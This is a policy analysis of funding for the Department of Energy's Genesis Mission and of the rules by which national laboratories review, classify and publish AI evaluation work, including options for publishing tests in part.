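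The "$5 billion" is the most misleading figure. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026), an Albuquerque newspaper story, calls Genesis "the DOE's $5 billion" program. But the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for research awards, datasets and facilities. An agency could presumably meet part of its commitment by counting AI research it already planned to fund.

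The five figures total about $8.3 billion, but that sum is meaningless. DOE has announced about $613 million of its own money if all the October awards fall within the March call, and $772 million if none do.

### What the president asked for and what Congress did

The president requested $7.09 billion for the Office of Science for fiscal year 2026, a cut of almost 14%, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress rejected the cut and provided $8.25 billion, $10 million more than the year before. The request for 2027 was similar. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) and the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

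| $ million | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,250 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| Its computing program | 1,116 | 1,104 | 1,175 |
| Office of AI and Quantum | None | 1,200 | 0 |
| NNSA | 25,404 | 32,802 | 27,072 |
| Its Weapons Activities | 20,378 | 27,441 | 22,069 |

The Office of AI and Quantum, which DOE created in late 2025, coordinates the department's Genesis work. The $1.2 billion proposed for the office would mainly have supported three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and some quantum computing. The administration planned to take the money from hydrogen projects that Congress had funded under President Biden, as Zhang explained in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). The budget for the under secretary for science, including the new office, would have grown by $116 million, but the Office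 of Science alone would have lost $1.1 billion, much of it from research.

The House Appropriations Committee left the new office unfunded when it approved its bill on May 20. The committee supported the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on November 12. It also rejected the $1.2 billion request and recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A ceiling limits Genesis spending and doesn't necessarily add to those offices' budgets.

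Neither bill is law. As of early December, DOE is operating under a stopgap that continues 2026 funding levels until December 11. All of these either set spending or propose it, unlike the FASST authorization, which was never enacted.

### No visible line for AI safety

The Office of Science's budget has lines for computing, materials and chemistry, biology, fusion and physics, but none is named for AI safety, assurance or evaluation. Neither are any of NNSA's main accounts. The full budget justifications run to hundreds of pages, and a small activity could well appear there as part of a larger program, in which case Congress wouldn't vote on it separately.

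The Genesis awards allow a partial estimate. Eight of the July projects are mainly about the security or assurance of AI. If all eight are Phase I projects, which receive $500,000 to $750,000 each, they total $4 million to $6 million, or 1.4% to 2% of the $293 million. If one is instead a large Phase II project, the total could reach about $20 million. ModCon's "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security" teams share its $30 million with about eight other teams. An equal split would give the two about $6 million together, but DOE hasn't published the actual split.

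Even with those amounts, nobody outside government could calculate a total for all the laboratories. NNSA's classified projects are missing, and work for other agencies may appear only in the sponsors' budgets, listed under the system the laboratory tested. Much assurance work happens while a system is being built, and engineers usually charge that time to the larger project. DOE could ask its laboratories to estimate that time, but if Congress took an interest, they would have an incentive to label as much of their work as possible "safety".

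Small awards are also exempt from one of Congress's routine checks. The Department of Energy's *General Provisions* for 2027 would require DOE to notify the appropriations committees three business days before making an award of $10 million or more. The eight July projects combined might not reach that amount.

The call did require Phase I teams to measure whether AI gives their research an advantage, and DOE decides after about six months whether they may compete for Phase II. That requirement is sensible for a program meant to speed up science, but a tool that saves a chemist weeks can still fail dangerously in rare cases. At a House hearing in December 2025, Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the Genesis Mission, listed computing capacity, datasets, models' problem-solving ability and adoption by scientists as measures of success, but not how often the models are wrong.

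### Did the science office divert research money?

Physicists began to worry soon after DOE created its new offices in late 2025. The science reporter Cho described fears that DOE would build the new offices from parts of the Office of Science, leaving the old office with the research that nobody else wanted. In March 2026 DOE said it would merge its high energy and nuclear physics programs, citing "synergy". All the physicists who spoke to ScienceInsider expected their programs' budgets to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis.

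The specific figures for large transfers come from weaker sources, two posts on the blog of Granted, which sells grant-writing software. Almeida (2026), in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, wrote that nuclear physicists at the laboratories would lose about a third of their program budgets in fiscal year 2026. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, wrote that DOE was moving nearly 10% of an $8.4 billion science budget to Genesis.

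The 10% figure looks too high. It would be about $840 million of a budget of roughly $8.4 billion, and the March call was worth only 3.5% of that budget. Adding the first $320 million brings the share to 7.3%, which is an overestimate because other DOE offices and the 2025 law paid for part of the total. The claim about nuclear physics is harder to assess. Congress raised that program's budget by 5%, from $826 million to $866 million, but much of the money pays for running large machines, so DOE could have spent the full amount on nuclear physics and still cut research grants.

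In November, Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis", according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying that the mission was "limited by funding" and that DOE needed to make the case for more.

DOE's position can reasonably be defended. Congress named AI among the Office of Science's priorities, and a nuclear physicist who wins a Genesis award to analyze collisions with AI is still doing nuclear physics. The first awards included projects in nuclear science and high energy physics. The public figures don't establish that DOE was "diverting" money, if that means taking it from physics altogether.

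But some other research very probably did get less funding. The Office of Science's regular budget grew by $10 million in 2026, far less than its likely share of the March call. Most of the early Genesis money came from DOE's regular appropriations, and IFP (the Institute for Progress) reported that this money included funding for efforts the Office of Science already supported. DOE could show how much funding shifted by publishing what each program spent on research grants in 2025 and 2026, with the Genesis awards marked.

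The dispute also affects AI safety research. The 2027 request would cut mathematics and computer science research within the computing program while increasing investment in AI and powerful computers, so basic work on why models fail could lose money even as total AI spending grows. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports a similar worry about universities. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator welcomed the Genesis awards but pointed to the proposed 55% cut to NSF, which has funded AI research for decades. NSF is also supposed to supply part of the $5 billion.

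### What donated computing does to independence

The companies' $2.5 billion is about four times the $613 million that DOE has announced, so they could have considerable influence over Genesis as a whole. If Congress keeps refusing large increases, DOE will depend more on the companies. "That's why partnerships are important," Gil told Wilkinson when discussing the shortage of money.

The comparison exaggerates the companies' contribution, though. A company can value access to its model at the retail price, which may be well above the cost of providing it, and may also count discounts, such as the one OpenAI offered to Genesis researchers. The $2.5 billion is therefore a poor measure of what DOE would have had to spend.

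Contributed computers raise fewer concerns than contributed access to commercial models. A chip company that lends a laboratory part of a supercomputer has little stake in whether the laboratory finds a flaw in a chatbot, and staff can run any open-weight model on the machine. When a developer donates access to its own model, it chooses the version and sets the usage limits. It may also be able to see the prompts, so it could learn what testers are looking for before they write up their work.

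Donations can also distort which models researchers study. If one developer gives generous credits and another gives none, researchers will learn far more about the flaws in the first company's models, even if the second company's model is more dangerous. This hardly matters for ordinary science, where turning down free computing would be foolish. For testing, DOE would do better to buy access on the same terms from every developer. Setting aside 1% of the Senate's proposed ceiling would provide about $4.7 million a year for this.

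### Multi-year work on yearly money

Money from annual appropriations is hard to plan around. The deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II is December 17, six days after the stopgap expires, although DOE may change it. Phase II would give a safety team three years, but a team that found AI too unreliable for a task might have trouble showing the "AI advantage" that DOE wants.

The plan for the hydrogen money shows that even a multi-year appropriation can be vulnerable. Congress provided the money in 2021, and five years later another administration wanted to spend what was left on AI supercomputers. Congress refused, but a future administration could propose something similar for unspent Genesis money. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without stronger protections in the 2027 laws, officials could delay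 or redirect research funds. The foundation is an advocacy group, but the hydrogen proposal makes its concern plausible.

Outside sponsors provide some protection, because a laboratory group with three customers can survive the loss of one. But each customer pays only for its own task. If the Air Force stops paying for tests of an image classifier, Homeland Security has no duty to continue them, and the staff will move to projects that can pay their salaries. Interruptions are especially damaging to AI testing, which is most informative when the same team runs comparable tests on each new model. Hiring new testers two years later wouldn't recover the missing results, especially if the developer had withdrawn the older models by then.

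A named budget line for AI evaluation would make the work easier for Congress to see and defend, but also easier to cut. Some laboratory managers may reasonably prefer to keep safety research inside a large computing program, where a hostile official is less likely to notice it. However, managers could then drop the research themselves without Congress or the public knowing.

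## Classification review and open publication

DOE requires its laboratories to check every paper for classified information before release and to make their research results public. These requirements hardly conflict for most work on AI security, because researchers attack public models with published methods. They conflict much more for work that only the laboratories can do, such as testing what information about nuclear weapons a model can provide.

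### From draft to release number

A Los Alamos paper goes through roughly the steps below, according to *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021), a guide for staff who write web articles, and *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018).

1. The author uploads the text to an online system, names the sponsor and any research agreement with a company, and states whether the work is patentable.
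2. The author chooses either a full review or a shorter route for subjects that the laboratory has already designated as unclassified.
3. For a full review, the author names a derivative classifier, who is a trained employee with authority to decide whether a document contains classified information, and a line manager. They must be two different people.
4. After both have reviewed the paper, the laboratory's Classification Office checks it and gives it an LA-UR number. The letters stand for "Los Alamos unlimited release".
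5. The author can then send the paper to a journal or post it on arXiv, a free online archive. The laboratory also reports it to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which runs the department's public repository.

Sandia has a similar process called Review and Approval, and its reports get SAND numbers.

The choice in the second step matters because a paper on a designated unclassified subject skips the Classification Office. A paper on fooling an ordinary image classifier would be a likely candidate for this shorter route, but one on AI and warhead design would not.

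Authors can give reviewers a deadline, but neither Los Alamos guide gives a typical review time. DOE's intelligence office reviews some manuscripts separately, and its review times vary with its workload and the length and subject of the text, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*. A shortage of reviewers can also cause problems. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* addresses a complaint that a Los Alamos employee had posed as a classifier for over a year. It makes four recommendations to help ensure that only authorized classifiers conduct reviews.

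### How a classifier decides

The main rules are in Department of Energy (DOE) Order 475.2B, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), which is still in force. Every document in a "classified subject area" needs a review, even if its author is sure it is harmless. *All Materials Within a Classified Subject Area Must Be Reviewed*, by the Oak Ridge cleanup contractor UCOR, defines such an area as any for which DOE has written classification guidance. If such a paper is intended for the public, the laboratory's Classification Officer or a classifier with written authority to approve public releases must review it.

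Classifiers compare the draft with written guides and look for statements that match a classified topic, rather than deciding for themselves whether a finding is dangerous. DOE had 128 such guides in 2022, and 88 of them contained a total of 3,374 topics on national security information, which officials classify under a presidential order (Department of Energy, 2022). Classifiers must also consider whether harmless facts in the draft would reveal a secret when combined.

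This works well when a guide covers the subject. If none does, the classifier has to ask the Classification Office and meanwhile protect the draft at the highest level it might need. If the draft may contain Restricted Data, the director of DOE's Office of Classification then decides, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Who is authorized to derivatively classify matter that contains RD, FRD*. A new kind of AI result in a nuclear field may therefore be treated as classified at first because no guide covers it yet.

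DOE has to review each classification guide in full only once every five years. That interval is reasonable for facts about plutonium, which don't change, but it is slow for AI because several generations of models could come out between reviews.

Classifiers at Los Alamos hold Q clearances and pass a test every two years. Sinkula says they are almost always senior employees with expertise in a relevant physical science or engineering field. They are well qualified to recognize a secret in a paragraph about bomb design, but they may know much less about whether someone could extract that secret from a trained model.

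Staff who make a reasonable mistake when classifying a document face no penalty. Negligent staff can lose their authority to classify, whether they classify too much or too little. The incentives probably still favor caution, because a leaked secret is more likely to cause a scandal than an unpublished paper.

### Secrets that aren't classified

A derivative classifier can't approve everything in a paper. At Los Alamos, other staff have to check it for personal data and export-controlled technical details.

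The Department of Energy's Order 241.1C, *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2024), lists what a laboratory must look for before release, including classified material, Controlled Unclassified Information, details of security at nuclear sites, companies' proprietary data and inventions that might deserve a patent. The patent check matters mostly because a laboratory that publishes an invention too early can lose its patent rights in many countries.

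DOE also keeps a "Science and Technology Risk Matrix" of sensitive research topics. Laboratories must have their own approval steps for restricted topics, and before publishing, they must notify the DOE office that paid for the research and the one that oversees the laboratory.

A Department of Energy order of February 23, 2026 also requires program offices to coordinate intelligence-related projects with the department's intelligence office, including projects that laboratories fund through LDRD (Department of Energy, 2026). A study of how foreign governments attack AI systems could easily fall under the order, even if the laboratory's director chose and funded the study.

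### The duty to publish

The general policy in favor of openness dates from September 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive responded to fears that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities and federal laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that open scientific communication contributed little to this loss of technology.

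Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, preferably before awarding the money. Agencies may not put other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Later administrations kept the policy. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (2001), Rice confirmed on behalf of President George W. Bush that it would "remain in effect" during a review of export controls. The Pentagon restated the policy in 2008 and again in a nearly identical memo, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Universities still rely on it, including Stanford University in the 2025 update of its *Fundamental Research* (2021).

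NSDD-189 limits what the government may restrict, but it doesn't require anyone to publish. Order 241.1C requires laboratories to send their results to OSTI without unnecessary delay, and it requires peer-reviewed papers to be available to the public as soon as they are published. The accepted manuscript is due at OSTI by the publication date, according to the University of Oregon's *DOE Data Management*. Under rules that took effect on October 1, 2025, researchers should also release the data behind a paper when the paper is published.

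These duties have some large gaps:

- Drafts, preliminary analyses and progress reports don't count as results, so a failed experiment may leave no public record unless someone writes it up.
- OSTI accepts records only for datasets that anyone may use. A secret set of test questions therefore has no entry, not even a title.
- Work that another agency pays for is covered unless the agreement excludes it, so a sponsor can negotiate an exclusion in advance.
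- DOE does not require researchers to share proprietary data.

### Which duty wins, and how to appeal

A paper that contains classified information can't be openly published, even if its author calls the work fundamental research. NSDD-189 names classification as the proper way to control research, and its exception for statutes covers Restricted Data, such as bomb designs, because the Atomic Energy Act controls that information. DOE's publication order also applies only within the limits of other laws.

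Critics saw problems with the exceptions early on. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memo revealed a loophole.

A laboratory may withhold an unclassified paper as Controlled Unclassified Information if a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or permits it. But NSDD-189 allows restrictions on unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. A restriction based on export control law is therefore much easier to reconcile with the directive than one based on policy alone.

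Oak Ridge withheld the results of its LDRD project on finding weaknesses in AI models as controlled information, but did not publish which rule justified this. If the team had found flaws in a partner agency's system, the laboratory could have a strong legal reason for secrecy. If the team had only run known attacks on public models, the work would look much more like fundamental research, and the laboratory would need a specific reason to withhold the results.

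NSDD-189 also gives little support for publishing results that depend on a company's secrets, because it separates fundamental research from proprietary research. If a laboratory tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, the directive doesn't release the laboratory from that agreement.

An author who disagrees with a classification decision can raise it with the classifier who made it, then with the laboratory's Classification Office. The author can also write directly to the director of DOE's Office of Classification at any time. The director must reply within 60 days, and nobody may punish the author for challenging the decision.

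The next step depends on the kind of secret. For national security information, the author can appeal to DOE's associate under secretary for environment, health, safety and security. If that official refuses or doesn't answer within 90 days, the author can appeal to an interagency panel outside DOE. If both replies take the full time allowed, the case reaches the panel after about 150 days.

For Restricted Data, the same DOE official makes the final decision on appeal, and the author can't take the case to the outside panel. Order 475.2B sets no deadline for this appeal. Most disputes over nuclear tests of AI would probably involve Restricted Data, so DOE alone would decide them, and the developer might replace the model before it did.

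An employee who thinks the guide itself is out of date can propose that DOE declassify the information. People outside the government can request a document under the Freedom of Information Act or ask DOE to review it for declassification, but only if they know it exists. Classification appeals do not cover a paper that a laboratory has withheld only because of export controls or a contract with a company.

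### Following a paper through its public traces

A released paper normally carries a notice that names the management contractor and its contract with DOE, and reserves the government's right to reproduce the paper. It normally also has a release number from the laboratory and an entry at OSTI that names the sponsor and the laboratory.

OSTI's entry for *How to Get an LA-UR*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory talk about the release process, has all of this information. The talk is numbered LA-UR-17-26023, so Los Alamos released it in 2017. The contract number in the entry belongs to the contractor that DOE replaced in 2018. Templeton's guide has the current contractor's number, 89233218CNA000001.

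The evidence suggests that the Office of Science's computing program funded SelfGrader, a 2026 method for detecting jailbreaks. That program usually funds work that scientists can publish, and the method needs no secret data, so there is little reason to suspect that classification reviewers cut anything important.

The Los Alamos study of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory has a longer public record, with announcements in July 2024, an article about the findings a year later, and the paper itself in December 2025.

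Like any public paper from the laboratory, this one had to go through release review. But a release number shows only that Los Alamos approved the final text, not whether a reviewer or OpenAI asked for changes, or why five months passed between the article and the paper. The official record also doesn't explain why the results for experts are missing. The researchers may never have run that part of the study, they may be saving it for another paper, or someone may have advised against publishing it.

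It can also be hard to trace a paper to its funding. Los Alamos's internal LDRD database adds a paper automatically only if the author lists LDRD as the sponsor and enters a valid project code. Papers without the code go on a list of "orphaned" records, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How do I get my LA-URs to show up in the LDRD* page. Counts of the program's papers therefore depend partly on how carefully authors enter this information.

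### Model weights, test sets and code

Classification review depends on a person being able to read the material. Sinkula describes DOE's definition of a document as any record of information in any physical or electronic form, which is broad enough to include a trained model. But no reviewer can read billions of learned numbers and decide whether they contain classified information. Staff can question the model and try to extract its training data. If they succeed, the model isn't safe to release, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that a better attack would work.

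The cautious approach is to protect a model at the level of the most sensitive material in its training data. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but it could restrict a useful model because of a few documents. A laboratory that hopes to publish a model would do better to remove controlled material before training, which is one reason the Genesis Mission's records of where data came from matter.

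Publishing a large set of answers from a language model on a classified computer would also take a lot of work, because someone would probably have to read each one. Normally, a classifier must review a printout from such a machine before anyone treats it as unclassified. DOE allows an exception for programs that produce consistent output. The Classification Officer can study the fields in a standard report once, and that decision covers every later printout. A language model seems unlikely to qualify because it can produce almost any text.

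Test sets are difficult to review because the questions may be unclassified individually but classified as a collection. DOE doesn't allow its usual paragraph-by-paragraph markings on a document classified for this reason, so a researcher can't use markings to pick out harmless questions to publish. Sinkula also describes a "Keystone Principle", under which staff may not split classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. Publishing a classified test set one unclassified question at a time would break this rule.

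Code has its own process, and Los Alamos gives software a separate LA-CC number after special checks. Under Order 241.1C, laboratories must send OSTI the source code of finished research software even when it can't be released to the public. OSTI could therefore hold the code for a closed program like Photon, Oak Ridge's attack tool, even if outsiders can't run it.

Some recent rules affect this work, although DOE wrote none of them mainly for AI:

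- A law of December 18, 2025, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), requires DOE to check documents that contain national security information for Restricted Data before releasing or declassifying them. This should slow the release of old records that a laboratory might want as training data.
- DOE sites are replacing the old "Official Use Only" label with Controlled Unclassified Information. UCOR set its own changeover for September 1, 2026, so similar papers from different sites and years may carry different labels.
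- The Genesis order requires DOE to write rules for sharing data and models, but DOE does not appear to have published instructions for reviewing model weights.

Order 241.1C is older than the Genesis Mission, and its list of research products doesn't mention model weights. OSTI expects to add new types of product as they emerge. Adding weights soon would make sense, because DOE has already started an initiative to release open-weight scientific models.

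### What a published evaluation can leave out

A paper can pass every review and still lack details that readers need to judge it. Test questions are the most obvious omission and the easiest to justify. Classified questions cannot be published, and even published questions become less useful if developers train new models on them, because a high score may then reflect memorization.

Leaving out scores by topic can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a laboratory gives two models the same 100 questions, 90 on textbook physics and ten on the hardest steps in building a weapon. The first model answers 50 of the textbook questions correctly and none of the weapon questions. The second answers 40 of the textbook questions correctly and all ten of the weapon questions. Both score 50%, but only the second model's results are alarming. However, scores by topic would also show an attacker which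 answers to trust, so a laboratory may have a good reason to keep them secret.

It is harder to justify withholding the names of models for long, because without them nobody can repeat a test or find out whether a later version is better. Some delay is sensible, since it gives the developer time to fix a flaw before it is made public. Oak Ridge's public account of Photon names no models, although naming an old open-weight model would embarrass few people.

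Failures are the results most easily lost from the public record, because authors can omit them before a reviewer sees the draft. The Los Alamos biology paper reported GPT-4o's mistake about the red button, one of its more useful findings. OpenAI's accounts of the much larger AI Jam Session list no failures, so readers can't learn anything similar from them.

### The case for closed results and the case for open ones

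The main argument for keeping results closed is that publication is permanent, a point Judge Warren made in the *Progressive* case. A published test with correct answers would also be worse than a magazine article in one respect, because attackers could use it to check which chatbots to trust on bomb design.

Some findings also stay private because the government would rather learn about a serious flaw confidentially than miss it. If every weakness became public, a developer might refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and then nobody would test it before release.

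The case for openness is that secret work can be poor and outsiders can't easily tell. For example, readers could see how weak the evidence in the Los Alamos biology study was only when the paper came out, five months after the laboratory's confident article. If Los Alamos had kept the paper secret, readers would have had only the article.

Open methods also help developers that have no agreement with a laboratory, including those that publish their models' weights. Officials who buy AI systems may rely on a test without having time to study it, so they benefit when outside experts find mistakes in it.

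For tests on nuclear topics, there is a convincing argument for keeping the questions, the answers and probably the scores by topic secret. The argument is much less convincing for the size of the test, how the graders worked, how often they disagreed, and whether the laboratory chose its passing score in advance. Those details help readers spot weak research but would hardly help anyone build a bomb. For attacks on ordinary public models, laboratories should normally publish nearly everything once the developer has had time to respond.

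### Ways to publish part of a result

Laboratories don't have to choose between full secrecy and full publication. The table compares four compromises.

| Form | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | The method and the results that remain | That the missing results don't change the conclusion |
| Public paper with a classified addendum | The reasoning in the public part | That the addendum supports it |
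| Warning signs shared at a lower level | Whether a filter built from them catches sample conversations | That the list covers the real dangers |
| Review by cleared outsiders | Who the reviewers were and what they concluded | Their competence and independence |

Publishing a redacted version of a classified report takes more work than an ordinary release. Two knowledgeable people must review it, one after the other, and the second must have separate authority to declassify documents. The published version must also state clearly that it is redacted. For unclassified work that contains a company's protected data, the DOE office funding the work can require two final reports, one protected and one public. It could make this routine for AI evaluations by putting the requirement in the original agreement.

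A paper with a classified addendum works best when authors plan the addendum from the start. They can then put the classified details there and write a public part that can be understood without them. If they wait until a reviewer starts deleting sentences, the remaining argument may not make sense.

NNSA shared a list of warning signs in this way for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Outsiders learned little because neither the list nor the test conversations are public. Even if Anthropic published the conversations, outsiders couldn't tell from the classifier's good score whether NNSA had left something important off the list.

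Cleared reviewers can examine everything, including the quality of the test questions. Congress's auditors and the Department of Energy's inspector general already conduct such reviews, and a February 2026 DOE order requires the department's intelligence office to cooperate with them. But the office applies a need-to-know standard to their inquiries, and even DOE's own site managers have "no presumption of access" to the most sensitive intelligence. Outside AI specialists would also need an employer or agency to sponsor their clearances. A panel drawn only from the laboratories and their contractors would have the necessary knowledge but might be reluctant to criticize a colleague's test.

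A laboratory could make any of these forms more trustworthy by publishing a digital fingerprint of its secret questions and passing score before running the test. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It wouldn't reveal the contents, but a cleared auditor could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results. A change to the passing score is otherwise very hard to detect in a secret evaluation. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the test was a good one.
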